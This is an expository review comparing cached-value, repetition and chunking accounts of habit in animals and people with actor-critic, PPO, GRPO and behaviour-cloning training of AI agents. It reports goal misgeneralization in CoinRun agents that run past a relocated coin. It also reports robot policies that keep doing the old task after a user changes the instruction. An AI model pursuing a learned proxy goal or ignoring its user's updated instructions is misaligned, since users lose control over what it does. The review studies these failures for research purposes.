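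An update that ignores reward can still build a stronger association for the option that is rewarded more often. Suppose left is rewarded 80% of the time and right 20%, and the agent picks whichever side was rewarded the last time it was tried, choosing at random if there is a tie. In the long run, it goes left on 80% of trials, which is about 40 left choices and 10 right ones in 50 trials. With a learning rate of 0.1 and associations that start at 0, left ends up at 0.99 and right at 0.65.

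An experimenter who saw only these choices could easily conclude that the agent had learned values. Most simple learning tasks offer two options, so there is only one wrong answer and experimenters can't compare different mistakes. This could explain why models of value learning have fitted so many experiments well.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports a registered result in favour of value learning, but none of the models it compared included working memory. The analysis also kept only people who could correctly report at least half of the points values afterwards. These people may have chosen the better shape because they remembered what it was worth, so their sensitivity to value doesn't show that a cached value was driving their choices.

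Outside the laboratory, reward seems to affect repetitive behaviour directly. In the Twitter data that Turner and colleagues analysed, people posted again sooner after a post received more Likes than their recent posts had led them to expect. Simulated users showed this effect if they learned from reward, but not if they only repeated their past posting rate. The real effect was larger than the best model predicted, so that model probably understates the role of reward. More frequent posters looked more habitual but did not learn from Likes any more slowly overall. The differences between people were small. The models also had no component for working memory or planning, so a user who noticed that a topic was popular and deliberately posted more about it would look like a value learner.

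### Practised sequences

The evidence for chunks comes partly from a task with two choices in a row. If a planner launches whole sequences, a habitual first choice should be followed by a habitual second choice. If cached values drive each step separately, whether the first choice is habitual should not predict whether the second is. Dezfouli and Balleine found the link that chunking predicts, both in people's choices and in their response times. Models in which a planner selects sequences also fitted the choices better than models in which a planner and a cache compete at every step.

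They concluded that cached values are unnecessary for explaining habitual actions. But Morris and Cushman later found signs of cached values, so people seem to both form sequences and learn values, at least over the few hundred trials of a typical laboratory session.

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes another way to measure chunking in people. On some trials, a person could either continue a practised sequence or pursue the current goal. The practised sequence made its next response easier to produce, which could help or hinder the goal-directed choice. This method detects chunking without devaluing an outcome, but it doesn't test whether the person would continue the sequence if the outcome were worthless.

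In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats practised a sequence of nose pokes into five holes to earn each reward, and the experimenters then devalued the reward. One group, called flexible, poked less in every hole after devaluation. In the other group, called invariant, devaluation reliably reduced pokes only in the first and third holes.

The chunking account predicts sensitivity at the first step, where the planner decides whether to start, and insensitivity after that. The result for the third hole doesn't fit this prediction. The data are also weaker than they look. The rats had earned a reward for every complete sequence, so they gave up quickly when the rewards stopped, and they produced so few full sequences that the experimenters had to count individual pokes instead. The invariant group also did not poke significantly more in some holes than in others.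 A reliable effect in one hole but not in the next does not establish a difference between the two.

In another procedure, rats wait for a lever to slide into the cage and press it five times for a reward, after which the lever slides out again. According to *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats quickly learn to perform the presses automatically, and devaluing the reward has relatively little effect on their pressing.

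This is hard for the chunking account to explain, because the reward comes at the end of the presses, where the planner should consider its value. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, by the procedure's designers, suggests that a clear signal that reward is available, such as the arrival of the lever, may encourage a direct link between the signal and the response. That would fit either cached values or repetition, since both attach an action to a situation.

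Brain recordings show that some neurons respond to a practised run as a unit. As rats learn to run through a T-shaped maze, neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, part of a deep brain structure that helps to select actions, come to fire most at the start and end of the run. This pattern is called task bracketing. *Investigating habits* placed a different reward at the end of each arm, used devaluation to test whether the running was habitual in the strict sense, and found the same bracketing. This is good evidence that the brain marks the boundaries of a sequence, but a skilled, goal-directed movement also has a beginning and an end, so the pattern may not be specific to habit.

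### A dopamine signal for action prediction errors

The repetition account predicts a teaching signal that depends on how unexpected an action is, regardless of reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found such a signal in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*).

The mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which triggered a burst of tones. A reward was available at a port on one side if most of the tones were low, and on the other side if most were high. The experimenters studied the tail of the striatum, the rear part of that structure, which receives input from the part of the cortex that processes sound. Mice with damage to this region learned more slowly and never became as accurate as healthy mice. Removing only the dopamine neurons that connect to it had similar effects.

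The team then used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum and in the ventral striatum, which is further forward. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse received a reward and dipped when it didn't, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording, and reward made little difference.

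A signal that accompanies movement could just reflect movement, so the experimenters tested several other predictions. An action prediction error should shrink as the mouse learns which way it goes after each sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum did fall over training, and changes in the animals' speed and turning did not explain the fall. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.

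In the most telling test, the experimenters replaced one of the sounds familiar to trained mice with white noise. When a mouse then made its usual movement, nothing had predicted the action, because the sound was unfamiliar. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose, as an action prediction error should. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine response to the cue fell, because the noise did not yet predict a reward. White noise had no significant effect on dopamine in the tail when the mice heard it while wandering around an open arena, so the noise alone did not cause the rise.

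In a direct test of whether the signal depends on value, dopamine in the tail did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected, or when the mouse could expect more or less reward from an action. Both changes affected dopamine in the ventral striatum. These experiments found two of Collingwood's three signs of an action prediction error: a larger signal after unexpected actions and no dependence on reward. They did not find the third, a shift of the signal to the cues that predict the action, as the sounds produced no clear response.

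To test whether the signal drives learning, the experimenters used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, just as the mouse left the central port to make its choice. Over a session, the mice increasingly chose the side opposite the stimulation. The stimulation didn't bias the choice on the trial when it happened, so the effect came from learning. Triggering the release when the mouse found out the result of its choice had no such effect.

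The extra dopamine did not seem to be rewarding, either. Mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it, and it did not bias their free choices between ports. The effects of natural variation in dopamine were consistent with the stimulation results. After a larger signal in the tail, a mouse was more likely to repeat its last choice and follow a similar path.

This signal cannot teach a mouse the task on its own. A simulated agent with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right equally often, because it had started that way. An agent with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and an agent with both learned it faster. Repetition began to help only after reward had made the correct choice more common. Similarly, switching off output neurons in the tail had no significant effect on the mice's choices early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently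 once they were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

In the simulation, the experimenters also let the actor that had learned from reward fade as reward prediction errors became small, so control passed to the repetition system without a separate arbiter. The critic still predicted the reward, but the repetition system no longer needed that prediction to choose an action. This is a specific biological proposal for how an animal could know what an action is worth and still act on a tendency that doesn't depend on that worth.

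The main gap in this work is that the mice were never given a devaluation test. The experiments establish a teaching signal for repetition, but only the models link it to habit in the strict sense. Most of the recordings come from six to ten mice, and the same region responds to threats such as loud sounds, perhaps through a different group of dopamine neurons. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may work the same way. That would matter a great deal because the experiments on lever-pressing habits implicate the dorsolateral striatum rather than the tail.

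### The dispute over value signals

Researchers often look for cached values in the brain by fitting a value-learning model to an animal's or person's choices, then searching for activity that correlates with the model's values or errors. Many have found such activity in the striatum. But Collins warns that this result can mislead if the model fits the choices without describing the process behind them. In the calculation above, the stronger association (0.99) goes with the 80% payoff and the weaker one (0.65) with the 20% payoff. A neuron that encoded only the strength of an association would therefore appear to encode value.

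Collins considers several ways to reconcile her results with the brain data. The striatum may support a more deliberate, memory-based kind of value learning, while repetition strengthens connections within the cortex. Or the striatum may learn cached values that have little influence on behaviour in many human experiments. It is also possible that all value learning depends on working memory. She thinks this last possibility is unlikely, because people still choose roughly as standard value-learning models predict when they are tested without feedback long after learning, when working memory can't help.

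The mouse experiments provide causal evidence. When Greenstreet and colleagues released dopamine in the ventral striatum while mice chose freely between ports, the mice came to prefer the port where they received it. Dopamine there can therefore teach an animal to favour an action, as a reward would. It is unclear whether the resulting values still drive an action after long practice. In trained mice, temporarily silencing the tail of the striatum impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a region usually associated with goal-directed action, did not.

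### How well each account is supported

The experiments support cached values better as an account of learning than of habit. Animals and people learn from reward prediction errors, and some human choices are hard to explain without stored values. But people who relied more on cached values were no less sensitive to devaluation, and part of what looks like value learning may be repetition guided by working memory.

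Of the three accounts, value-free repetition now has the most direct evidence for its mechanism. A dopamine signal in mice strengthens actions whether or not they are rewarded, and people come to slightly prefer choices just because they have made them more often. But neither line of work has shown that an action strengthened by repetition alone continues after its outcome is devalued. An experimenter could test this in mice by using stimulation to strengthen one of two equally rewarded actions, then devaluing the outcome of both.

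There is good evidence that people and rats join practised actions into chunks, but much less evidence that chunking is why they ignore devaluation. Experiments on rats have given conflicting results about which steps of a sequence become insensitive to devaluation. In the clearest result, rats performed a whole sequence less often after its outcome lost value, which shows that a chunk as a whole can remain goal-directed.

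## Training rules: where value goes when the critic is removed

In a trained network, the training rule helps determine whether a stored value still drives a practised action.

A Q-learning network is the clearest case of a cached value. It takes a situation as input and outputs the stored value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. After long training at the junction, the network outputs about 1.0 for left and 0.4 for right. These values cause the choice, since lowering the output for left below 0.4 would make the agent turn right.

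An actor outputs action probabilities, such as 0.99 for left and 0.01 for right, rather than values. Once the developer discards the critic, value information remains only if the training rule put it into the actor's weights.

### How reward changes action probabilities

An actor usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a|s) = e^θ(s, a) / Σₐ′ e^θ(s, a′)

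Here θ(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s. In a large network the scores depend on shared weights, but the rule is easiest to follow if we treat each score as a separate number that training can adjust.

Policy-gradient training moves the scores in the direction that most increases expected reward. Fox and Loewenstein give the general result:

∇J = E[Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)]

J is the expected total reward, ∇ is the slope with respect to the scores, and E is an average over the situations and actions the policy produces. The simplest version, REINFORCE, estimates Q(s, a) by adding up the rewards the agent collected from that action to the end of the trip.

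For a softmax policy, the logarithm of π(a|s) is the score of the action taken minus log Σₐ′ e^θ(s, a′). A small increase in the score of an action b changes the first term only if b is the action taken, and it raises the second term at the rate π(b|s). The slope is therefore x(b) − π(b|s), where x(b) is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others.

Training can also subtract V(s) from Q(s, a) without changing the average update, because x(b) − π(b|s) averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The difference between Q(s, a) and V(s) is the advantage, A(s, a), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. The update becomes

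θ(s, b) ← θ(s, b) + α · A(s, a) · (x(b) − π(b|s))

The bracket is an action prediction error. It has the same form as the one in Miller and colleagues' model of habit, with the policy's own probability in place of habit strength. An actor therefore learns from action prediction errors scaled by value. If the advantage were always 1, the rule would strengthen whatever the agent did, as the repetition account proposes. (With a demonstrator's actions in place of the agent's own, it would be behaviour cloning.)

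Suppose the agent is initially equally likely to turn left or right at the junction, so the junction is worth 0.7. A left turn has an advantage of 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, taking it raises the score of left by 0.015 and lowers the score of right by the same amount. A right turn has an advantage of −0.3, which reverses the direction of the update, so taking it also raises the score of left by 0.015. Under pure repetition, the right turn would have made another right turn more likely.

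The action prediction error also makes a well-practised actor slow to change. Suppose the probability of turning left has reached 0.99 when the juice becomes worthless, and training continues. Each left turn now brings less reward than the critic predicted, but the bracket is only 0.01, so the scores barely move. The critic soon learns that the junction is worth very little, and left turns no longer fall short of its prediction. After that, nearly all further change comes from the one trip in a hundred on which the agent turns right and gets water.

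On average, the probability of turning left would take about 1,350 trips to fall to 0.5, or about 170 from a starting probability of 0.9. The cached-value agent with the same learning rate gave up the left turn after nine trips. An actor that keeps learning can thus look much like an agent with a repetition habit, because it changes mainly when it does something else. But worthless left turns never strengthen its tendency to turn left, as they would in the repetition agent.

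### PPO and training without a critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, adds a limit on how far the policy can move in one round of training. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out its objective. For each action taken, the actor tries to increase

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

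where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and left starts the round at 0.5, the actor gains nothing by pushing left above 0.6. PPO usually also includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The critic has a separate objective, which is to reduce the squared error of its value predictions. If the two are separate networks, the critic affects the actor's weights only through A.

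Some methods do without a critic. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in the answer.

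If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The group average replaces the critic by estimating how well the current policy does on that prompt. But it lasts for only one update, which makes it what Fox and Loewenstein call a "volatile" value estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation removes even more information about value. If two of eight answers are correct, the update is almost exactly the same whether correct and wrong answers earn 1 and 0, 10 and 0, or 1 and 0.99.

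### Is this kind of learning value-free?

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether policy-gradient learning avoids value. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) argues that it does, because it improves behaviour directly without first learning what each action is worth. The paper concludes that policy-gradient models explain several behavioural and neural findings more simply than models in which people compare learned values. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* provides some support. In nine mice learning to collect a reward, a REINFORCE-type model fitted behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

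Fox and Loewenstein reply that the policy-gradient equation already contains a value term, Q(s, a). They add that the two families of methods differ in what they store. A Q-learning agent stores values and derives its policy from them at each choice, while a REINFORCE agent stores a policy and recalculates values after each trip. In their view, value enters because the agent's objective is to maximise total reward, so changing the algorithm can't remove it.

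They also question whether policy-gradient models are simpler. Such a model may have fewer parameters to fit, but a REINFORCE agent has to store a whole episode before it can learn from it, while a Q-learning agent can update after every step.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes using value to learn from using it to choose. Policy-gradient and actor-critic methods use value only while learning, whereas Q-learning also uses it when choosing. For habits, this distinction resolves most of the dispute. Fox and Loewenstein are right about the training algorithm, and Bennett and colleagues are right about an actor at the moment of choice. The second view applies when an experimenter devalues an outcome for a frozen actor, because the actor is no longer learning.

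Sripada also argues that a finished policy still carries information about value, because an optimal policy selects the actions that maximise value. This is true, but the information is much weaker. If a policy turns left 99% of the time, we can infer that left was the better choice during training, but not how valuable it was then, let alone how valuable it is now.

### What the actor keeps

*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) shows how much information about value an actor's weights can lose. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may learn always to take the third action and end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth action then has the same weight as the worst one, even though it is as good as the third. Chance early in training decides which of the two best actions the actor learns to take.

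An actor keeps more information if it trains with an entropy bonus. Suppose the bonus has weight τ, called the temperature, so the policy maximises

Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) − τ · Σₐ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

Setting the slope to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives π(a|s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/τ). For any two actions a and b, it follows that

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ

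At this soft optimum, the actor encodes the differences between values but not their level. With a temperature of 0.4, payoffs of 1.0 and 0.2 produce a gap of 2 in log-probability, so the agent takes the better action 88% of the time. Payoffs of 10 and 9.2 produce the same policy, whereas a Q-learning network would output different numbers in the two cases. Recovering even the differences requires knowing the temperature, because payoffs of 10 and 2 with a temperature of 4 would also give 88%.

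Language-model training often replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(a|s) · e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where π₀ is the pretrained model's policy. Differences in value between actions appear in how much their log-probabilities have changed since pretraining. The final probabilities alone could be misleading, since a phrase may be likely just because it was common in the pretraining text.

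The relation between log-probabilities and values fails under several common conditions:

- **No entropy bonus or penalty.** The gap in log-probability keeps growing for as long as training continues, so it reflects the amount of practice as well as the difference in value. With juice worth 1.0, water worth 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, an actor that starts at 0.5 turns left with a probability of about 0.89 after 100 trips and 0.99 after 1,000.
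- **Training that stops early.** The scores may still be far from the optimum, especially in situations that the agent rarely visited.
- **Shared weights.** An update in one situation also changes the scores in others, and a small network may be unable to represent the right differences everywhere.
- **Rescaled rewards.** GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each group, so no single temperature relates the model's probabilities to the original rewards.
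- **Later choices.** When an action leads to further choices, Q(s, a) has to include the entropy bonuses the agent will earn there, so it no longer equals expected reward alone.

People, too, sometimes choose as if they had learned how options compare but not how good each one is. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was better. When later offered the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, people tended to choose the punishing one, even though it could only bring losses and the other could only bring gains. An actor would do this because it had learned to favour one option and avoid the other. A value learner could also do it if it stored each value relative to the average for its pair.

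Because the level is lost, the earlier test for a stored value needs to change. In that test, juice was worth 1.0 at one junction and 0.6 at another, while water was worth 0.4 at both. This separates a cached value from a habit strength, but an actor at a soft optimum would also have different scores at the two junctions, because the gaps between the payoffs differ. The experimenter could instead offer 1.0 and 0.4 at one junction and 1.6 and 1.0 at the other, so that the gap is 0.6 at both. A Q-learning network would still need different outputs for the two junctions, whereas an actor can use the same scores at both.

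### An actor that ignored its critic's values

An early experiment showed that a critic can be a poor guide to its actor's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

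To see what the critic had learned, the team compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, where the coin used to be.

The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, so an actor that moved toward the highest-valued positions should have stopped there or come back.

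The training rule could have produced this behavior because moving right was nearly always a good action during training. The game ended when the agent reached the coin, so the actor never had to learn to stop at the wall. It also chose its moves without access to the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as pursuing an objective of moving right. A strong tendency to move right in most situations, together with skill at jumping over obstacles, would explain the result equally well.

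The experiment shows that someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. It was not a devaluation test, since the coin was still worth 10 points. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it.

### What separate actors and critics represent

Many actor-critic systems use one network for both the actor and the critic, with a small output layer for each. In these systems, deleting the critic removes only its output layer. The shared layers remain and may still contain information that the critic used.

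Garcin and colleagues studied what changes when the actor and critic have separate networks. In one of their examples, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor needs to distinguish only situations that call for accepting from those that call for rejecting. An ideal critic needs to represent how much reward is still to come, which depends on how many parts remain. Neither representation is enough for the other task. An agent given only the critic's value could not tell a good part from a defective one, and would do best to reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the episode.

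The team then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes CoinRun, and measured how much information the networks' features carried about various quantities. The table shows how these amounts changed in PPO agents when the actor and critic stopped sharing features.

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
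| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

Most of the changes match the assembly-line example. The actor's features became more informative about actions, and the critic's became more informative about how the game unfolds. But the actor's features also became more informative about future reward, even though the actor wasn't trained to predict it.

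Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data. The critic influences which actions training strengthens, and so which screens the agent sees. With separate networks, those screens revealed more about future reward. The share of this information that the actor's features captured did not change significantly. An actor may therefore contain information about value only because the game's images do, so finding expected reward in its activity does not show that it computes expected reward in order to choose actions.

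### Habits from the agent's own trajectories

An actor can also become inflexible because of the data it learns from. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, identify one way this happens, which they call policy confounding. As an agent settles on a policy, it keeps following the same few paths. Along those paths, some observations predict reward only because of how the agent behaves, and the network may come to rely on them.

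In one experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. At first, it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location indicates which signal it saw, so the network can stop storing the signal without losing any reward. When the experimenters then added a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other, PPO agents could no longer choose the correct goal reliably.

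The formal definition of confounding compares observing a feature with setting it. When the agent follows its usual policy, being at the green goal always means a reward of +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter puts the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. A network's internal summary of its situation is confounded when observing that summary and setting it lead to different rewards or next situations.

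Suau and colleagues also trained Q-learning networks, which continued to perform well off their usual paths in all three mazes they tested. Their training data, rather than their stored values, protected them from such habits. A Q-learning network learns from a store of past experience, which includes trips made under earlier policies. When the experimenters cut this store from 100,000 steps to the most recent 10,000, the Q-learning agents also began to fail on the ice. PPO agents kept their performance on the ice when a random action replaced their chosen one 20% of the time, but random actions did not always help in the other mazes.

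The choice between raw reward and advantage matters as well. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that when the network's summary captures everything relevant, the advantage equals

A(s, a) = (1 − π(a|s)) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃(s, a))

where Q̃(s, a) is the average value of the other actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. At the junction, an agent that turns left 99% of the time gets an advantage of 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.006, for another left turn, and −0.594 for a right turn. Common actions therefore produce small updates and rare ones produce large updates. A more general version of the equation extends this to rare situations that the network's summary fails to distinguish from common ones.

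In one of Suau's mazes, the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door. It nearly always has the key by the time it nears the door, so a network that learns from raw values is trained on many cases in which moving towards the door leads to a reward of 1, and it may learn to ignore the key. If the policy takes the best action 90% of the time, the advantage of that move is only 0.006 with the key but −0.994 without it, so learning from advantages gives the rare failures far more weight. PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in all three mazes when forced off their usual paths, while those that learned from raw values did poorly.

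The earlier PPO agents had failed despite using advantages. Suau suspects this was because most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the tiny advantages of common actions large again. In the key maze, agents with this rescaling did fail when they started near the door without the key. All these experiments used small grid mazes, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks.

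Policy confounding is not habit in the strict sense, because the outcome keeps its value and the agent fails to obtain it. But the same process could make a network insensitive to devaluation. Suppose the juice is sometimes spoiled during training, and signs at the junction and beside the left lever show its condition. The agent learns to turn left only when the juice is good. From then on, the sign shows good juice whenever the agent reaches the left lever, so the network can ignore that sign without losing reward. If the juice spoils after the turn and the sign changes, the agent may press the lever anyway.

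An agent running an action chunk would make the same mistake, but if it were placed directly in front of the lever, it would not press it. An agent with the confounded policy would still press, because it learned to ignore the sign at that lever, however it reached the lever.

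## Training rules: behaviour cloning and language-model pretraining

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so there is no critic to discard after training. It makes the demonstrator's action in each situation more probable. Language-model pretraining does the same for the next token, with the preceding text as the situation. Of the common forms of training, these two are the closest to value-free repetition.

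### Cross-entropy and the habit rule

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log π(a|s), where a is the demonstrator's action. The loss is 0 if the network gave that action a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The slope is the same as in policy-gradient training, so each example changes the scores by

θ(s, b) ← θ(s, b) + α · (x(b) − π(b|s))

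where x(b) is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for the others. This is the policy-gradient update with the advantage fixed at 1. All that is left is the action prediction error, which also drives learning in Miller and colleagues' model of habit.

Suppose the junction has a third path, straight on, and the demonstrator turns right. The table shows one update with a learning rate of 0.1. The last row applies the habit rule to an agent whose habit strengths start at the same three numbers.

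| | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Demonstrator's action, x | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action prediction error | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Change in score | −0.06 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Network's probability after | 0.573 | 0.326 | 0.100 |
| Habit strength after | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The loss falls from 1.20 to 1.12 whether the right-hand path leads to water, poison or nothing.

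Both rules use the same error, but the habit rule applies it to the action's strength, while cross-entropy applies it to a score that the softmax turns into a probability. Over many examples, the strength and the probability both come to track how often the action occurs. If a demonstrator turns left 70% of the time, a clone with enough training does too. A habit agent may exaggerate the preference, because habit models often put the strengths through a softmax, as *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* does. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 and a scaling constant of 5, that agent would turn left 88% of the time.

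A bigger difference is that a large network has no separate entry for each situation, as a table of habit tendencies does. A language model rarely receives the same long text twice, and each update changes its response to many related texts. Its training rule may be as simple as the habit rule, but the network can learn much more from that rule than a table can.

### Copying someone else's actions

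A habit controller learns from the agent's own behaviour, whereas a clone learns from someone else's. If the juice spoils and the developer keeps training the clone on the old demonstrations, it will keep turning left. In a habit agent, those trips would strengthen the tendency to turn left, but the clone's trips won't, because they aren't in its training data. If the developer instead trains the clone on its own unfiltered actions, the tendency will drift at random, as it did in the agent that only repeated itself.

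New demonstrations can change the clone quickly. Suppose it turns left with probability 0.99, and a demonstrator who knows about the spoiled juice now turns right every time. At a learning rate of 0.1, the clone becomes equally likely to turn either way after about 28 demonstrations, whereas the actor trained on reward needed about 1,350 of its own trips. The demonstrator plays the same role as the goal-directed controller in Miller and colleagues' model. A clone with no information about the juice's worth stops seeking it only after the demonstrator has stopped.

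### Demonstrators with goals

Demonstrators usually act for a reason, and a clone may learn something about that reason if it helps to predict what they do. Suppose a sign at the junction shows good juice in nine demonstrations out of ten and spoiled juice in the tenth, and the demonstrator turns left when the juice is good and right when it is spoiled. A network that ignores the sign does best by giving left a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33. A network that uses the sign can bring the loss close to 0. Training therefore favours using the sign, and the clone will turn right when it shows spoiled juice, even though the clone was trained without reward. If the juice is good in every demonstration, ignoring the sign does not increase the loss.

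Pretraining text is more like the first case, because a model that tracks what someone wants will predict their next words better. So a value-free training rule can produce a policy that responds to devaluation, as long as news of the devaluation is in the model's context.

Some evidence from chess suggests that imitation can produce computation about the future. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites signs of learned look-ahead in networks that were trained to imitate a search program but pick moves without running a search. However, those networks also learned to predict who would win, so imitation may not be the only cause of the look-ahead.

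Information about a goal can also stop being useful for prediction partway through a task. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in π0 and π0.5, two robot policies that learned from demonstrations to act on camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, identical bowls stood on a stove and on a cabinet, and the instruction named the one to put on a plate. The policies followed a new instruction in 80 of 80 trials when the experimenters changed it at the start, but in 2 of 80 when they changed it 15 steps later, although the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on the bowl.

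The main test changed the instruction after this cut-off but before the grasp. π0.5 followed the new instruction 1.2% of the time, finished the old task 71.9% of the time and otherwise completed neither. This is close to a devaluation test in which the model's input conveys the change in value, since the new instruction means the user no longer wants the first bowl moved, but the robot usually moves it anyway.

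Li and colleagues explain the result much as one would explain why a clone ignores a sign that never changes. Each demonstration has a single instruction throughout. Once the arm is heading for the stove, the images already show what the task is, and the instruction adds no information. Li and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores the instruction from that point on has exactly the same training loss as one that uses it, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. The proof covers both cross-entropy and the loss used to train these robots.

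Two further results support the explanation. A probe given only image features, computed without the instruction, identified the task at least 96% of the time by step 10, about when the policies stopped responding to new instructions. When the new instruction kept the same object but changed its destination, π0.5 followed it in 48 of 48 trials up to step 40. The images don't show the destination until the arm starts carrying the object there.

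The failure looks more like a situation triggering an action than like an action chunk running to its end. When the experimenters discarded the robot's queued actions and made it choose again, it still followed at most 5% of the new instructions. When a scripted controller first moved the arm to a position from which the policy normally picks up the other bowl, it followed 93.1%. These results come from simulation, with two closely related policies.

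### Copycat policies and causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan and colleagues, 2019) identified the general problem that a clone can learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on what causes it. Giving the clone more information can then make it perform worse.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, described a common failure of behavioural cloning, the copycat policy, which repeats its previous action. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and then sets off. On a recording of this driver, a policy that always repeats the last action makes only one mistake, when the light turns green, but if it were driving the car, it would never set off. They proposed that copycats arise when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated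 and the network can infer the earlier ones from its inputs.

To test this, they trained networks to clone experts that controlled six simulated bodies, then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' for all six bodies. For the humanoid, the prediction error was nearly 40 times lower. Some clones of the expert that ran as a "half-cheetah" never started to move.

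A copycat looks like an extreme case of perseveration, but it repeats whatever it did last, having learned to do so from a demonstrator's runs of identical actions. An experimenter could distinguish it from a strong habit by forcing one right turn at the junction. A copycat that can see its last choice would keep turning right, whereas the well-practised habit agent had only a 0.16 chance of turning right again. The value of the juice would make little difference to either agent.

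Evidence from recent robot policies is more mixed. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change places between attempts. Contrary to what the researchers expected from earlier work, policies given a history of past images did not collapse, mainly because they learned to predict 50 actions ahead. Policies that predicted only 10 actions ahead did much worse. Even the 50-action policies fell well short of one given the true state of the task.

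Sobol Mark and colleagues blame the narrow range of histories in the data. Experts seldom make mistakes, so once a clone makes one, its history is unlike any it trained on. To test this, they gave the network extra training to encode how many buttons it had pressed, which it needed to know to do the task. It encoded the count better on new expert demonstrations, but its success rate on the task fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Evidently, a network can learn to encode the right quantity from cues that are reliable only when an expert is acting.

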